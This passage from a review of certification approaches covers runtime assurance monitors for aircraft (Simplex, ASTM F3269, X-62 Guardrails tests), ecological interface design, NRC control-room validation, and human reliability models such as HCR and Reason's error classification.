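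The more serious doubt is how flexible the Executive is. Its goals are explicit, which is a feature of Rasmussen's knowledge level, but a plan that lists a trigger, a condition and some actions is very close to a rule of the form "in this state, do that". Programmers wrote all the plans in advance. When the aircraft needs a new route around closed airspace, the planner computes it, and Webster and colleagues assumed in their proofs that it does this well. They therefore verified a sophisticated rule-based system that leaves the most knowledge-based part of its work to a component they didn't verify. This is useful, since errors in following rules can ruin a good plan, but it falls some way short of certifying knowledge-based behaviour.

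### Confining a function that nobody has verified

Checking an answer is often easier than proving that a program always finds good ones. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program too complicated to verify, and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but prevent it from adding, changing or deleting anything, and then check whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program. Sha points out that this would be true even if a person did the sorting in place of the fast program.

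A steering command is harder to check, because whether it was right may depend on what happens next. Sha's Simplex architecture checks whether the command would leave the vehicle in a state from which a simple, trusted controller could recover it. If the command might take the vehicle out of such a state, the system rejects it. Otherwise the system accepts the complex controller's command without establishing that it is right. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new controller for normal flying and a second one based on control laws that the Boeing 747 had used for over 25 years. The new controller was supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the second could handle.

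Rasmussen had reasoned similarly when he noted that a reactor's protective system can limit the risk of an accident without anyone predicting what the operator will do. Runtime assurance extends this to software. A simple, checked monitor takes control from a complex function before the function leaves safe limits.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out the arrangement for aircraft. ASTM, an international standards body, published the first edition in 2017. The complex function, which might be a neural network, normally controls the aircraft. An input manager checks the incoming data, and a safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a threshold. When the behaviour crosses the threshold, the monitor triggers a switch that transfers control to a recovery function, a backup controller that engineers have checked.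 The threshold lies inside a set of outer bounds to leave room for the recovery. If the aircraft also crosses the outer bounds, the system has failed.

The arrangement protects an aircraft only in conditions where both the monitor and the recovery function work. ASTM expresses this as the overlap of two sets:

coverage = (conditions where a monitor can detect the problem) ∩ (conditions where a backup can keep the aircraft safe)

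Designers have to work out this overlap and keep the aircraft within it. A monitor that detects icing is no help if none of the backups can fly an iced-up aircraft.

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains that the monitor and the backup need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed alone. If a failure could be catastrophic, developers must build both to the highest level, using standards such as DO-178C. Runtime assurance therefore keeps the first position's methods but applies them to a much smaller program. Developers can then improve the complex function after certification with little change to the approval, which would be a great advantage for software they retrain often. The FAA's early reaction was "you have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy", according to slides from NASA, whose research fed into the 2017 edition of F3269.

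In one of ASTM's examples, the unverified component is a person. The US Air Force has fitted F-16s with a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes control, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. ASTM acknowledges that the pilot has a licence, but says that a licence doesn't fully address the ways people fail, such as becoming disoriented. Supporters of confinement can make the same argument about licensing a machine, that a good examination result is welcome but doesn't remove the need for a monitor.

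*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of CPS* (2021) describes a case study in which neural networks with known imperfections steered a group of simulated F-16s. Two aircraft collided when the networks had direct control. With a monitor and backup, the group avoided the collision by flying a pattern like a roundabout, which emerged from this arrangement.

### How early the monitor must switch

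The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed, which may be long before anything looks wrong. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 100 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted airspace, and the backup is a level turn with the wings banked at 45 degrees. The radius of such a turn is

R = V² ÷ (g × tan φ)

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. Here that gives 100² ÷ (9.81 × 1), or about 1,020 metres. The aircraft gets one full radius closer to the boundary before it is flying parallel to it. If detecting the problem, switching and rolling into the turn take three seconds altogether, the aircraft covers another 300 metres first. The monitor must therefore switch at least 1,320 metres from the boundary, about 13 seconds before the aircraft would cross it.

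Doubling the speed would quadruple the radius and increase the distance to about 4,680 metres. Banking at 60 degrees would cut the original distance to roughly 890 metres, but everyone on board would feel twice their normal weight. A wind of 20 metres per second towards the boundary would add about 400 metres to the original distance.

These distances are a drawback of confinement, because the monitor must intervene before it is clear whether the complex function would have turned away by itself. If engineers set the threshold early, the monitor will interrupt many harmless manoeuvres, but if they set it late, an unexpected gust may carry the aircraft across the line. ASTM tells designers to define an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent the system from switching rapidly back and forth.

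### Fourteen tests on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report a trial of a smoother form of runtime assurance on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. Their system, Guardrails, doesn't wait for a threshold and then take over completely. It continually calculates where the aircraft would go if the backup manoeuvre began at once, and mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

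command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

When the aircraft is well inside the limits, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the margin shrinks, λ rises, reaching 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe.

The team tested Guardrails in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2024. A human pilot deliberately tried to break its limits on altitude, position and load factor (the force on the aircraft and pilot in multiples of normal gravity). Guardrails completed all 14 test points. In one test, the pilot tried to fly above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits for ten minutes.

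The measured load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had kept the commands within the limit, but the real aircraft responded in more complicated ways than the model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more authority, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control.

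Fourteen successes are encouraging, but a system that failed one such test in ten would still pass fourteen in a row nearly a quarter of the time. Most of the assurance has to come from the mathematical proof that the limits hold for a simplified aircraft, treated as a single point in still air. The overshoots were small and harmless, but they showed that a real aircraft behaves differently from the simplified one. The trial also used a pilot in place of the unverified function. A determined pilot is a good adversary, but software might approach the limits in ways a pilot wouldn't think of.

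Some tests also caused rapid losses of speed. Guardrails didn't control airspeed, and none of its limits prevented this. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air. This is a sensible improvement that engineers thought of after a flight exposed the need for it.

### When there is no safe state

A monitor needs a safe state to bring the machine to. A sorting program can always restart and a factory robot can often stop, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, and a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Guardrails' backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which needs thrust. On flight 1549 that backup would have been useless within seconds of the bird strike, because the aircraft could only descend. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, addresses a version of this problem. A physical failure can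 change how a vehicle responds, so a backup designed for the healthy vehicle may no longer work. The paper proposes a more robust design for such cases.

A fallback can also be wrong for a situation its designers hadn't considered. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible for a driverless taxi, but a Cruise taxi in San Francisco did so with a pedestrian underneath it.

The limits are themselves rules that people have to write. A monitor that strictly enforces a forbidden boundary would turn back Fisher and colleagues' failing drone, even if it then crashed among people. Verified reasoning and confinement conflict here because the monitor would block the decision that the principles layer exists to make. Engineers could let the principles override the monitor, but then they would be relying on the reasoning again. They could also program the exception into the monitor, but only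 if they anticipate it.

When NASA's researchers combined several monitors, including ones for ground collisions, airspace boundaries and forced landings, they added what they called a "moral compass" to determine when safety should come before the mission and when human life should come before the vehicle. This ranking of principles inside the confining system is probably unavoidable once an aircraft has more than one limit, but it makes the monitor more complex and therefore harder to verify.

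Some limits are hard to specify. During flight testing, pilots perform aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers only partly understand, and a useful warning has to come before the danger is obvious. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that learns from simulated flights when to warn the pilot, so engineers don't have to work out each warning condition by hand. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting warning levels that keep the error rate within a chosen bound. Such guarantees generally depend on new cases resembling those used for calibration, so they are weakest for an aircraft that behaves unlike its simulation.

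### Detecting when the certificate no longer applies

Even if nobody can list every unforeseen situation, a machine might still detect when it has left the conditions its certificate covers, and take some precaution. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, calls this self-certification. The name is slightly misleading, because the machine doesn't issue itself a new certificate.

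To do this, the machine needs a safety model, which records the limits and assumptions on which the authority based its approval, and a self model, which describes the machine's parts and what each should be doing. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second starts reporting 10 times, the machine can infer that the sensor has a fault. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong values is harder to detect, though a description of plausible data may help.

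In their worked example, an unmanned aircraft must send its status to a ground station at least once a second. Its self model defines the antenna as working if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, the aircraft records the antenna as not working, and a monitor concludes that the aircraft can no longer send and has broken the requirement. This doesn't strictly follow, because the antenna may have lost only its ability to receive. Fisher and colleagues leave the decision-making program to check whether the antenna can still send. If it can, the flight can continue within its certificate. If it can't, the program looks for another way to communicate and, in the worst case, makes an emergency landing.

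The proposal is only an architecture. Engineers would have to write the monitors by hand, since safety documents are long, informal and difficult to translate automatically. Fisher and colleagues also accept that nobody can model the real world completely. A machine can detect a broken assumption only if somebody has recorded it and given the machine a way to measure it.

Engineers can partly compensate by choosing broad assumptions. At Three Mile Island, a monitor that compared the water entering and leaving the cooling circuit could have detected the loss without a list of possible leaks. But it wouldn't have identified which valve had stuck or what to do about it, and a power station has no equivalent of an emergency landing, so someone would still have had to work out what was wrong.

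## Fourth position: certify people and automation as one system

Anyone diagnosing the accident at Three Mile Island as it happened would have relied on the gauges, the procedures, their training and their knowledge of what the automatic controls were doing. Supporters of the fourth position argue that reliability in unforeseen situations comes from this combination, so an authority that approves each part separately can miss it. Many of them work in cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew partly out of Rasmussen's research and treats the people and machines doing a job as a single unit.

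Flight 1549 supports this position. Tests of the flight computers would not have assessed Sullenberger's decision to land on the river, and his licence was no evidence of whether the stall protection would still have electrical power. Parts that pass separately can also fail together, as happened on the 737 MAX, where the pilots were licensed and MCAS met its specification.

On this view, nobody can say whether a flexible controller is acceptable without knowing who will work with it. It may be dangerous unless the crew can see what its actions are meant to achieve and have time to correct it.

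### What separate approvals leave out

In July 1993, researchers and officials met near Toulouse to discuss how authorities might certify the human side of aviation systems. Wise, Hopkin and Garland, who edited the proceedings, *Human Factors Certification of Advanced Aviation Technologies* (1994), observed that methods for approving different components had developed separately and that none could deal with the whole system in operation.

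Jean Paries, of the French air accident investigation bureau, reported that only four of the 330 paragraphs in the airworthiness code dealt with pilot error, although it was widely said to contribute to about 70 per cent of accidents. He inferred that regulators saw error as a matter for pilot training and procedures. Otherwise, they relied largely on test pilots, who compared a new cockpit with the ones they already knew. When computerised cockpits arrived, authorities concentrated on whether two pilots could manage the workload, and much less on whether they would know which mode the autopilot was in. A count of paragraphs is a crude measure, and this one covers the rules of the early 1990s, but mode confusion later featured in accidents.

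Daniel Maurino and Vincent Galotti, writing about the International Civil Aviation Organization's role, compared a system to a three-legged stool: equipment, procedures and personnel. Human factors specialists had worked on the equipment for decades, mostly on "knobs and dials", and authorities had begun to require pilots to learn about human limitations. Hardly anyone had examined the procedures in the same way. Maurino and Galotti wanted authorities to treat all three as one system.

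### How automation changes the remaining work

In 1951, Paul Fitts, the psychologist whose phases of learning Rasmussen later borrowed, compared what people do better with what machines do better. Such comparisons became known as MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at", according to *The ironies of human factors* (2025). A designer can use one to give each task to whichever performs it better. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that Fitts and his colleagues already saw that a fair comparison requires a research programme to collect performance data.

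Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that refining the lists won't help. Automating a task changes the rest of the job, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. The lists miss this because they treat automation as a substitution, in which a machine takes over one task and the rest of the job stays the same. An autopilot relieves the pilot of holding altitude, but the pilot now has to know which mode it is in, what it will do next and when to distrust it. These tasks are new, so they don't appear on a list of the old ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already argued that the tasks left to people may be the hardest. Instead of asking who does what, Dekker and Woods would ask of people and automation, "How do we make them get along together?"

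If they are right, an authority can't work out how well a pilot and an autopilot will perform together by adding the pilot's record of flying by hand to the autopilot's test results. Comparisons of ability are still useful, as in Cummings's case for automating tasks that need constant attention, but an authority can't use them to predict what the person will do during the rest of the shift.

One project presented near Toulouse was an attempt to design for this. Irène Gaillard and Marcel Leroux described an electronic assistant for French air traffic controllers. Its designers began by studying how controllers think. Controllers save effort by assuming that each aircraft will behave normally, while they watch a few values that would show otherwise. In heavy traffic they may stop watching these values, and can then miss an aircraft that does something unusual.

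The assistant used about 3,000 rules to pick out the other aircraft that mattered to a given one. Even with more than 25 aircraft in the sector, it never selected more than 12, fewer than the 15 or so that Gaillard and Leroux thought a controller could handle efficiently. It was designed not to tell controllers where the conflicts were or how to solve them, so that they would keep practising both tasks. Gaillard and Leroux wanted to test whether controllers using the assistant anticipated problems better, settled doubtful cases earlier and could still cope with unexpected events. Nobody could have answered these questions by testing the rules alone.

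### Ecological interface design

Rasmussen's levels have had more practical influence on displays than on any other part of the combined system. *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design* (Rasmussen and Vicente, 1988) presented an early version of ecological interface design, a method of making displays that show the constraints of the process so that operators can reason about unforeseen faults. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) gives the full argument.

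Designers had usually chosen a set of accidents and worked out what information an operator would need to diagnose each one. By definition, this can't cover an accident that nobody put in the set. Vicente and Rasmussen started instead from the plant in working order. As long as nothing is broken, physics and the plant's design keep the measurements in fixed relationships. For a tank of water, one of these is:

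change in stored water = water in − water out.

A fault breaks at least one of the relationships that normally hold between quantities in the plant. Nobody knows beforehand which one, so the display should include every relationship that matters to the plant's goals and every quantity in those relationships. Designers can find them by working through Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, from the plant's purpose down to its parts.

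The method has two aims. The display shouldn't force operators to think harder than the task requires, and it should support skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Vicente and Rasmussen supported the first aim with an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people either estimated size by eye or calculated it. The estimates made by eye were rarely exact but always close. People who calculated got the exact answer more often, but their answers varied more than ten times as much.

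Operators also tend to rely on a display's appearance, even when they know better. In one of Erik Hollnagel's experiments, control engineers often treated a process as if it were physically laid out the way the screen showed it. In another study, people estimating the causes of a failure from an incomplete diagram tended to ignore the causes it left out, and technical experts did the same. Vicente and Rasmussen concluded that designers should accept this habit and make the display's appearance trustworthy.

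Their first principle, which supports skill-based behaviour, is that operators should be able to act directly on the display, for example by moving an object with a mouse instead of typing a command. Small elements should also combine visibly into larger ones, much as a practised musician reads a group of notes as one unit and plays it as one movement.

The second principle supports rule-based behaviour. Each cue on the display should correspond consistently to one constraint of the process, so that a rule attached to the cue still works in unusual conditions. The pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island broke this principle because it no longer indicated how much water was in the circuit once the water reached boiling point and pockets of steam formed. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted a display that showed operators directly that the coolant had reached boiling point. The operators could then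 have responded correctly by following a cue, without reasoning about steam.

The third principle, which supports knowledge-based behaviour, is that the display should present the plant as an abstraction hierarchy. This gives operators a mental model on the screen, so they can trace causes and effects without keeping the whole plant in their heads.

### Two displays for the same process

Vicente and Rasmussen's example is DURESS, a simulated plant with two reservoirs in which operators control flow and heat. They compared a conventional display, which showed the component settings and the operator's target values, with an ecological display, which also showed variables from the higher levels of the hierarchy that describe how the plant is functioning.

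Suppose one reservoir springs a leak. With the conventional display, the operator sees the valve settings and may notice a reading drifting from its target. To find out why, the operator has to work out how much water those settings should deliver, compare it with the amount leaving, and decide whether the difference explains the problem. If the display also shows inflow, outflow and stored water together, the operator can see that the reservoir is losing water although the measured flows balance. Either water is escaping somewhere or a sensor is wrong. The operator can reach this point without a leak procedure, and can then check the parts around that reservoir. In an early trial, people with expert knowledge of such processes diagnosed faults better with the ecological display.

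Control engineers had already used similar relationships to build automatic fault detectors. Vicente and Rasmussen gave the information to operators and left the diagnosis to them. They admitted that designers can't display a constraint they don't know about, and that some quantities have no suitable sensor. Real readings never balance perfectly, so operators have to judge how large a mismatch indicates a fault. They may also overlook or misinterpret a mismatch.

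Still, a certifier can check a display of this kind against the physics of the plant to see whether a balance is missing, without listing the accidents that might upset that balance. This check comes closer than most requirements to covering unforeseen events, but it covers only what the crew can see, so the authority also has to watch the crew to learn what they will do.

### How the NRC reviews a control room

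The nuclear industry has the most developed method for certifying people and automation together. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, Revision 3, 2012) divides the review of a plant's human factors into twelve elements. The applicant first studies problems at earlier plants, decides which functions to give to people and which to automation, and analyses the resulting tasks. It then settles the staffing, identifies the human actions that matter most to safety, and designs the displays, procedures and training. Finally, it tests the finished design, checks the plant as built, and monitors it during operation.

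The NRC tells applicants to allocate functions by using human strengths and avoiding human limitations, which is close to the practice that Dekker and Woods criticise. But after checking that the control room has every alarm and control the tasks require, and that each follows accepted design guidelines, the applicant must also show that crews can run the plant with it, a step called integrated system validation. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues developed the method for the NRC in *Integrated System Validation* (1997).

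Crews of licensed operators work through accidents and ordinary operations on a simulator that reproduces the control room, including its noise, lighting and the delay before a reading changes. The operators can't belong to the design organisation or have taken part in earlier evaluations, and the applicant may not choose crews known to be good. The crews receive the same kind of training as the plant's real staff, until their performance stops improving, but they don't practise the test scenarios. The testers must have had no part in the design. They record how the plant behaves, what the crew does, how well the crew understands the situation and how hard its members are working.

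The scenarios must include failed instruments, sudden changes in workload, automatic systems that the crew has to monitor, and tasks for which no detailed procedure exists. The NRC gives the example of a broken tube in a steam generator, where water from the reactor heats separate water to make steam. The main sign of a break is radiation on the steam side. If the radiation monitors have also failed, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and level. These could have other causes, so the crew has to reason from how the plant works.

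Hiding one fault behind another like this would be unfair in a licensing examination, but validation tests the control room rather than the crew. If a crew fails, the applicant must find out what in the design, procedures or training contributed, and resolve any failure to meet a pass/fail standard before the design is accepted. The method could also be used for a controller that made its own plans, by giving the crew scenarios in which the plan was good, bad or hard to understand. Like any simulator test, though, it would cover only the scenarios that someone had thought of.

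### Snapshot or continuous review

In Wise and colleagues' proceedings, Thomas Bernard, an occupational health and safety specialist at the University of South Florida, feared that certification would become a "ballistic blessing", after which nobody controlled what happened to the system. He also expected manufacturers to aim for the minimum acceptable standard, which might become unacceptable as knowledge improved. He preferred continuous review, in which experience from the field feeds into new designs. A certificate might then mean only that an auditor had found the review programme active.

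René Amalberti and Florence Wibaux raised a related difficulty from French experience with automated cockpits. Pilots keep developing expertise after an aircraft enters service, but the certification requirements stay the same. Like the power-station operator who learned to recalibrate the frequency meter, pilots who have flown an aircraft for five years may have found shortcuts that no test crew used.

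The NRC's last element, which requires the plant's owner to monitor human performance, is a partial answer. The owner must ensure that the conclusions of the validation "remain valid with time" and that later changes to the plant don't significantly reduce safety. The validation therefore becomes a baseline for later performance. Monitoring works best for tasks that crews do often enough to show a trend. It may never reveal that a crew has become worse at diagnosing a broken tube when the radiation monitors have failed, because that combination may never occur. The owner would have to keep testing it on the simulator.

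Some contributors wanted more than any such programme could provide. Ronald Small and William Rouse distinguished evaluation, which can show that a system behaves correctly, from certification, which must show that it cannot behave incorrectly. No trial with human crews could meet that standard. Peter Hancock thought infallible certification was inherently impossible.

### Cost and changing crews

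Testing the whole system is expensive. The applicant needs a faithful simulator, several trained crews, detailed scripts and a pilot study with other participants. A control room may have thousands of displays and controls, so the NRC reviews only a sample of conditions. Supporters can reply that American nuclear plants need a simulator for training anyway, and that the NRC may not require a new validation for a minor change. This argument is weaker in aviation, where many airlines may fly the same aircraft with their own procedures and training. Paries reported that some certification programmes had included up to a hundred flights in airline conditions, with mixed crews of airline pilots and test pilots. Even a programme of that size samples very few of the crews who will eventually fly the aircraft.

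The approved system also changes whenever a new crew comes on shift. A few successful crews are weak evidence, because even if one crew in ten would fail in a control room, the chance that six crews all pass is better than even. The NRC therefore requires participants who vary in age and experience, as the real staff do, and allows a margin of error because real performance may vary more than performance in the tests. Minimum staffing and common training also limit the differences between crews. Some relationships in the system, such as the balance between inflow and outflow, hold for every crew, which is a good reason to build displays around them.

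A more awkward problem is that a capable crew might get a poor design through its tests by working very hard. Vicente and Rasmussen noted that experienced operators can often compensate for bad equipment in normal conditions. The NRC's measures of workload and understanding can show when a crew reached the right result with little margin, but they help only if the applicant treats such a result as a warning.

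Victor Day, another contributor to the proceedings, worried about who would take the blame when controllers and machines were so closely linked. Approving them as one system could make this worse, since a manufacturer might point to the crew's part in the tests and an airline to the manufacturer's design. An authority could reduce this risk by keeping separate approvals for people and machines and adding a test of the combination, as the NRC does when it licenses operators and also reviews the control room.

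The position depends most of all on having people who can contribute. In some of the operations EASA is now considering, the human user might be remote or absent. An authority could still test remote supervisors together with the vehicles they watch, including how many vehicles one person can handle and how long that person takes to understand a problem. If understanding the problem takes longer than the vehicle can wait, the vehicle has to handle it alone, and testing the two together won't make the vehicle any more capable of that.

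## How reliable are people when no rule fits?

Three of the four positions rely on people's ability to handle unforeseen events, either as a backstop for the automation or as a standard for judging machines. Their supporters therefore need to know how well people reason in situations they weren't prepared for. The evidence comes from error counts, simulators and ordinary flights, which measure different things.

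### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The British psychologist James Reason built the best-known classification of human error on Rasmussen's levels. In *Human Error* (1990), he first asked whether the person's plan was right. In a slip, the plan is right but the action goes wrong, as when a pilot means to raise the flaps but raises the landing gear. In a lapse, memory fails, as when a mechanic returns from an interruption and forgets the last bolt. Both belong to the skill level and usually happen when the person's attention is elsewhere.

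A person makes a mistake when they carry out their plan as intended but the plan is wrong. In a rule-based mistake, they use a good rule in the wrong situation or use a bad rule. The operators at Three Mile Island made a rule-based mistake when they trusted the pressurizer gauge. In a knowledge-based mistake, the person reasons from an incomplete or wrong mental model, often with too little time to check it.

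Reason combined three studies that had sorted errors by level, and found that about 61 per cent were skill-based, 27 per cent rule-based and 11 per cent knowledge-based. These shares depend heavily on how often people work at each level, so the low share of knowledge-based errors does not mean that people are most reliable when they reason things out. Reason pointed out that knowledge-based errors are few in total, but frequent relative to the opportunities for them.

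Suppose a crew performs 10,000 actions and makes about 100 errors, divided among the skill-, rule- and knowledge-based levels in Reason's proportions. This table's split of the 10,000 actions is invented.

| Level | Actions | Errors | Errors per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 9,000 | 61 | 0.7% |
| Rule | 950 | 27 | 2.8% |
| Knowledge | 50 | 11 | 22% |

With 500 knowledge-based actions instead of 50, the knowledge-based error rate would fall to 2.2 per cent. An authority that wants to rely on human reasoning needs the error rate per attempt, which it can't calculate from Reason's shares of errors because nobody counted the attempts.

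### Assigning an error to a level

The counts also depend on someone's judgement about the cause of each error. Suppose a chemical plant's log records that an operator opened valve B when valve A was needed. The entry would be the same if the operator had reached for A and turned B, which is a slip, or had misread the situation and followed the procedure for a different one. It would also be the same if the operator had worked out from a wrong idea of the pipework that B would work, or had known the correct procedure and ignored it to keep production going.

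Hollnagel and colleagues described how much an analyst must interpret to get from a record of events to a statement about the operator's thinking. The analyst starts with fragments, such as checklists, computer logs and comments, and can arrange them along a time line fairly easily. Translating the time line into terms such as "diagnosis" or "choice of procedure" turns a description into an explanation, and the analyst needs a theory to do that. Routine plant reports usually contain only a checklist and some free text about an abnormal event. Interviews after an incident add the operators' own account, and researchers who use a simulator can replay the session and ask the operators what they were thinking.

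People who use the same three levels still classify errors differently. In his teaching notes, *Rasmussen*, Johnson counts incorrect recall of a correct rule as a rule-based error. Reason treated many memory failures as lapses, which he placed at the skill level. This kind of difference could easily move several percentage points from one of Reason's shares to another.

### The Human Cognitive Reliability formula

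Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating the probability that a person fails at a task in a hazardous system. Taylor and Rasmussen had objected in the 1970s that analysts were applying failure rates from routine work to emergencies, in which operators think differently. In 1984, Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic proposed a method that gave each of Rasmussen's levels its own curve. They called it Human Cognitive Reliability, or HCR, and it estimates the probability that a control room crew has still not responded after a given time:

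P(t) = exp{ −[ (t ÷ T½ − γ) ÷ η ]^β }

Here t is the time available and T½ is the median response time, by which half of all crews would have responded. The other three numbers depend on the level:

| Level | β | γ | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.407 |
| Rule | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.601 |
| Knowledge | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.791 |

In this method, γ is the earliest possible response time, as a fraction of the median. The other two numbers set how quickly the probability of no response falls after that.

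Suppose crews take a median of 5 minutes to respond to a fault and have 20 minutes before it damages the plant, so that t ÷ T½ is 4. If the analyst classes the response as knowledge-based, the calculation is:

(4 − 0.5) ÷ 0.791 = 4.42

4.42^0.8 = 3.29

P = exp(−3.29) = 0.037

About one crew in 27 would fail to respond in time when the response is knowledge-based. The same calculation gives a failure rate of 0.9 per cent for a rule-based response and about four in a million for a skill-based one.

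Analysts could also adjust the median for the crew's experience and stress and for the quality of the displays. A high workload, for instance, raised the median by 28 per cent. In this example, the median would rise from 5 to 6.4 minutes, and the probability of failure at the knowledge level would roughly double, to 7.3 per cent.

The three curves necessarily give a probability of one half at the median, so they differ mainly in the probabilities they give for the slowest crews. Simulators also provide the least evidence about these crews. Researchers would have to run hundreds of thousands of sessions to check a figure of four in a million directly.

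The formula has two drawbacks that matter particularly at the knowledge level. It covers only failures to respond in time, so analysts have to calculate the probability of a quick but wrong response separately. It also needs a median response time, which analysts can estimate by running crews through a fault on a simulator or by asking experts. Both methods require someone to have thought of the fault, so analysts have no median for one that nobody has foreseen.

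### The Operator Reliability Experiments

The Electric Power Research Institute, which carries out research for American power companies, tested the method in the second half of the 1980s. In its Operator Reliability Experiments, licensed crews dealt with accidents on training simulators, and researchers timed their responses to each cue. If HCR was right, dividing each time by the median for that task should have sorted the results into three groups, one for each level.

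The results did not fall into those groups, and the three curves did not survive. How much crews varied seemed to depend more on how the cue was related to the action than on the level that analysts had assigned. An alarm that calls for an immediate response is one kind of cue, for example, and a slowly rising temperature that the crew must stop before it reaches a limit is another. The institute replaced the curves with a single formula, known as HCR/ORE:

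P(t) = 1 − Φ[ ln(t ÷ T½) ÷ σ ]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ measures how widely crews' response times spread around the median. Analysts choose σ according to the kind of cue. If crews have four times the median response time available, a σ of 0.6 gives a failure probability of about 1 per cent, and a σ of 0.8 gives about 4 per cent.

The experiments counted against HCR but not necessarily against Rasmussen's distinction. HCR depended on assigning each task to a single level, which he had warned against. The plants also had procedures for most of the simulated accidents, so the crews may not have spent much time at the knowledge level.

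HCR/ORE is still in use. Kancev and Hausherr (2025) compared it with an older method while building a new risk model for the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland, to see how much the choice of method changed the plant's estimated risk. The experiments also produced a way of collecting data, and *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology* describes software that automated it, partly so that instructors could use the results in training.

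Others have kept looking for numbers that fit the levels. In *Learning Curves in Control Rooms*, Duffey and Saull replaced elapsed time with accumulated experience and compared the result with French and American data from plants and simulators. *Quantification of human behavior levels by extending Rasmussen's SRK model* (He and Söffker, 2023) studies how time pressure and training move people from one level to another. This is closer to Rasmussen's view that practice moves a task between levels.

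The best check on any of these methods is to make predictions and then watch real crews. The NRC took part in an international study that did this, using a research simulator at Halden in Norway, and an American study followed. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes the scenarios and predictions in both. In the American study, nine teams of analysts predicted how crews would do, and most methods had two teams working separately. Teams using the same method sometimes reached quite different predictions, so the estimated probability of a human failure depends partly on the analyst.

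### Nuclear crews beyond their procedures

Researchers can also choose a fault that the procedures don't fully cover and see whether crews work it out. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, did this with up to 11 crews from each of two American nuclear plants. The crews usually had four or five members. They didn't know the scenario in advance, except for a few members who had seen it and were told to stay passive. Each plant ran a version of each of two emergencies, giving 38 runs to analyse.

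In the first emergency, water leaked from the reactor's high-pressure cooling circuit into a low-pressure system that removes heat after a shutdown. A relief valve sent some of the water to a tank inside the containment building, the tank burst, and radiation alarms went off in the building. An ordinary leak inside containment has the same symptoms, so the emergency procedures led crews towards that diagnosis. Meanwhile, pressure built up in the low-pressure system. At one of the plants, a pipe in that system burst in a neighbouring building, and the procedure then required crews to find and isolate the leak but included no instructions for doing so.

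An early alarm had pointed to the low-pressure system, but six of that plant's 11 crews missed it among the others. Four of the five crews that noticed it traced the problem early. Of the six that missed it, four identified the problem only after a telephone call from an instructor playing an operator in the other building. One crew found the missed alarm by going back through the printout.

By the end, eight of the 11 crews had a single explanation for the symptoms in both buildings. Two thought there were two separate leaks, and one had only a vague idea that something was wrong with the low-pressure system. Seven crews mentioned that two valves between the systems might be open, which was one of two plausible causes, but only two crews had them checked. Most of the others dismissed the idea because the valves were supposed to be shut, with their power disconnected.

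Three crews started with a poor explanation and later replaced it with a better one, which each time came from a different person. Three cases are not many, but they support the argument for assessing a crew as a whole, since testing only the person with the first idea would have missed the correction.

The second emergency began with a loss of the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor. While following the procedure for lost feedwater, crews had to open and close a relief valve, which then kept leaking although its indicator showed it as closed. At one plant, the only relevant guidance was a caution that crews might have to start emergency cooling by hand if conditions got worse. Starting it would deal with the leak but could delay the recovery of feedwater. Most crews didn't realise that they were free to decide, few showed signs of weighing the two goals, and most waited until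 they reached a limit for which the procedure gave clear instructions.

Crews at the other plant restored the feedwater, but the rules then sent them to a procedure with steps that would have cut it off again. Most crews recognised that these steps were wrong for the situation and didn't follow them. The two plants had different crews and training, so the comparison is loose, but crews may find it easier to see that a step will undo their own work than to use a freedom the procedure barely mentions.

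In each of the four scenarios, at least one crew failed to find the source of the problem and deal with it. Roth and colleagues put the failure rate at roughly 10 per cent of crews. This is probably the most useful single figure on the reliability of human reasoning in a control room, but it is imprecise, because four failures in 38 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 25 per cent, even before allowing for crews that took part in both emergencies. The rate also depends on what counts as failure. In the burst-pipe scenario, three of the 11 crews never reached the full explanation, but only one clearly performed worse than the rest.

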